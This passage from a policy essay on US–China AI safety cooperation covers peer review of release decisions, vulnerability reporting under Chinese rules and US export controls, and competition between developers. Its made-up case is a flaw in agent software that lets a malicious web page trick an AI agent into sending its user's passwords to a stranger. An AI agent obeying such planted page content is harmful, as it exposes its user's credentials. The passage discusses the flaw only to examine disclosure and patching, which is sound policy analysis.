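Peer review is the most ambitious task, because a developer would have to let outsiders watch how it decides that a model is safe to release. Reviewers from a competitor would see test results for unannounced products, and an American host would have to check whether showing anything to a Zhipu engineer counted as an export. Reviewers could stick to management questions, such as who can stop a release, whether staff can raise concerns and how quickly the company can switch off a misbehaving agent. Or the body could use trained auditors, as IATA does, instead of competitors' staff. Auditors could check a company against its Seoul framework once it was published. Each country could also audit its own developers by a common method, though foreign regulators might distrust a Chinese state laboratory's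 verdict on DeepSeek, as they would its verdict on Huawei.

### A flaw in agent software

A made-up case shows how the rules would work. A developer in Hangzhou finds a flaw in an open-source program that companies around the world use to run AI agents. The flaw lets a malicious web page trick an agent into sending its user's passwords to a stranger. The American company that maintains the program needs 20 days to write and test a patch.

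Under the Chinese rules, the developer's options depend on whom it wants to tell.

| Recipient | When the Chinese developer may or must tell them |
|---|---|
| The American maintainer | At once |
| MIIT | Within two days if the developer's own products contain the program; otherwise voluntary, on the narrow reading of the rules |
| Other developers in China | Probably at once, in private |
| Foreign developers, the Frontier Model Forum or FIRST | Once the flaw is public |
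| The public | When a patch exists, or earlier after assessing the case with the maintainer and reporting to MIIT and the police ministry |

A company that finds a flaw in a popular agent program probably uses the program itself, so it would have to tell MIIT, perhaps within 24 hours if national security or the public interest were at stake. Chinese officials could then know about the flaw for about 18 days while users everywhere were still exposed.

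American law lets the maintainer listen to the developer but may limit the reply. If the developer is not on the Entity List, the two can normally work on the repair together. If the developer is Zhipu, which is on the list, the maintainer might need a licence to explain an unpublished detail of the repair, even though the program's code is public. BIS's controls on hacking tools make an exception for reporting a flaw to whoever is responsible for repairing it, but information exempt from those controls is usually classed as EAR99, which the Entity List still covers. The maintainer could avoid the problem by publishing the patch, since the export rules stop applying to information once it is public, but the patch would show attackers where the flaw was.

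The maintainer may also warn other companies that use the program. If it belongs to the Forum, it can tell Google and Anthropic on the first day. They would then learn from an American company what the Chinese company that found the flaw was not allowed to tell them. If the maintainer also warned Chinese users, each one that had built the program into a product would have two days to report the flaw to MIIT. The maintainer might well wait and tell them on the day of the patch. Chinese companies would then have no head start on the attackers, even though one of them had found the flaw.

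If attackers began to exploit the flaw before the patch was ready, a maintainer that sold the program in Europe would also have to warn the authorities there within 24 hours.

A body with Chinese members could do little about the reporting laws, but it could help companies fix flaws faster. It could keep an up-to-date contact at every company, so that someone who found a flaw in Hangzhou could reach the right engineer within the hour, and it could ask members to help test each other's patches. Such help might matter more than any confidentiality rule. If the maintainer finished the patch in 7 days instead of 20, officials would know about the flaw before the public for 5 days instead of 18.

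### Competing over the thing under review

Sceptics of the nuclear power comparison can fairly object that nuclear operators rarely compete for each other's customers, whereas AI developers sell the models that a reviewer would examine. An engineer who sees how a rival tests its agents also learns what the agents can do, and better methods of controlling a model often make it a better product. Harjani expects companies in both countries to keep "pressing for an advantage" whatever their governments agree. Bessent sees the American lead as the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks, which suggests that helping a Chinese developer improve could be dangerous.

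Competition alone does not prevent cooperation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for many of the same customers, and they still exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum. Huawei and Qualcomm spent months fighting over 5G's channel codes inside a standards body that both needed. Chinese developers are in a different position mainly because of the accusations of copying and the rivalry between the US and Chinese governments. Those problems matter a great deal when members discuss an unreleased model's abilities, but hardly at all when they define an incident. A competitor also gains little from learning who at DeepSeek can cancel a release.

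But the Forum's best-known joint effort is directed at a common competitor. It shows that American rivals will work together to protect their sales, but not that they would share as much about their own mistakes, or share anything with the competitor. American and Chinese developers would need a stronger motive, such as the nuclear operators' fear of paying for each other's accidents.

There is some evidence that AI developers have a commercial reason to help prevent each other's accidents. The Hugging Face attack was OpenAI's failure, but it added to calls for independent safety evaluations and common standards, which would apply to other developers too. But governments may not react to an AI accident abroad as Italy did to Chernobyl, by closing its own reactors. If a Chinese model caused a serious accident, Washington might ban only Chinese models, and American developers would gain customers.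 They would then have little commercial reason to help prevent the next Chinese accident. The same would be true of Chinese developers if Beijing banned only American models after an American accident.
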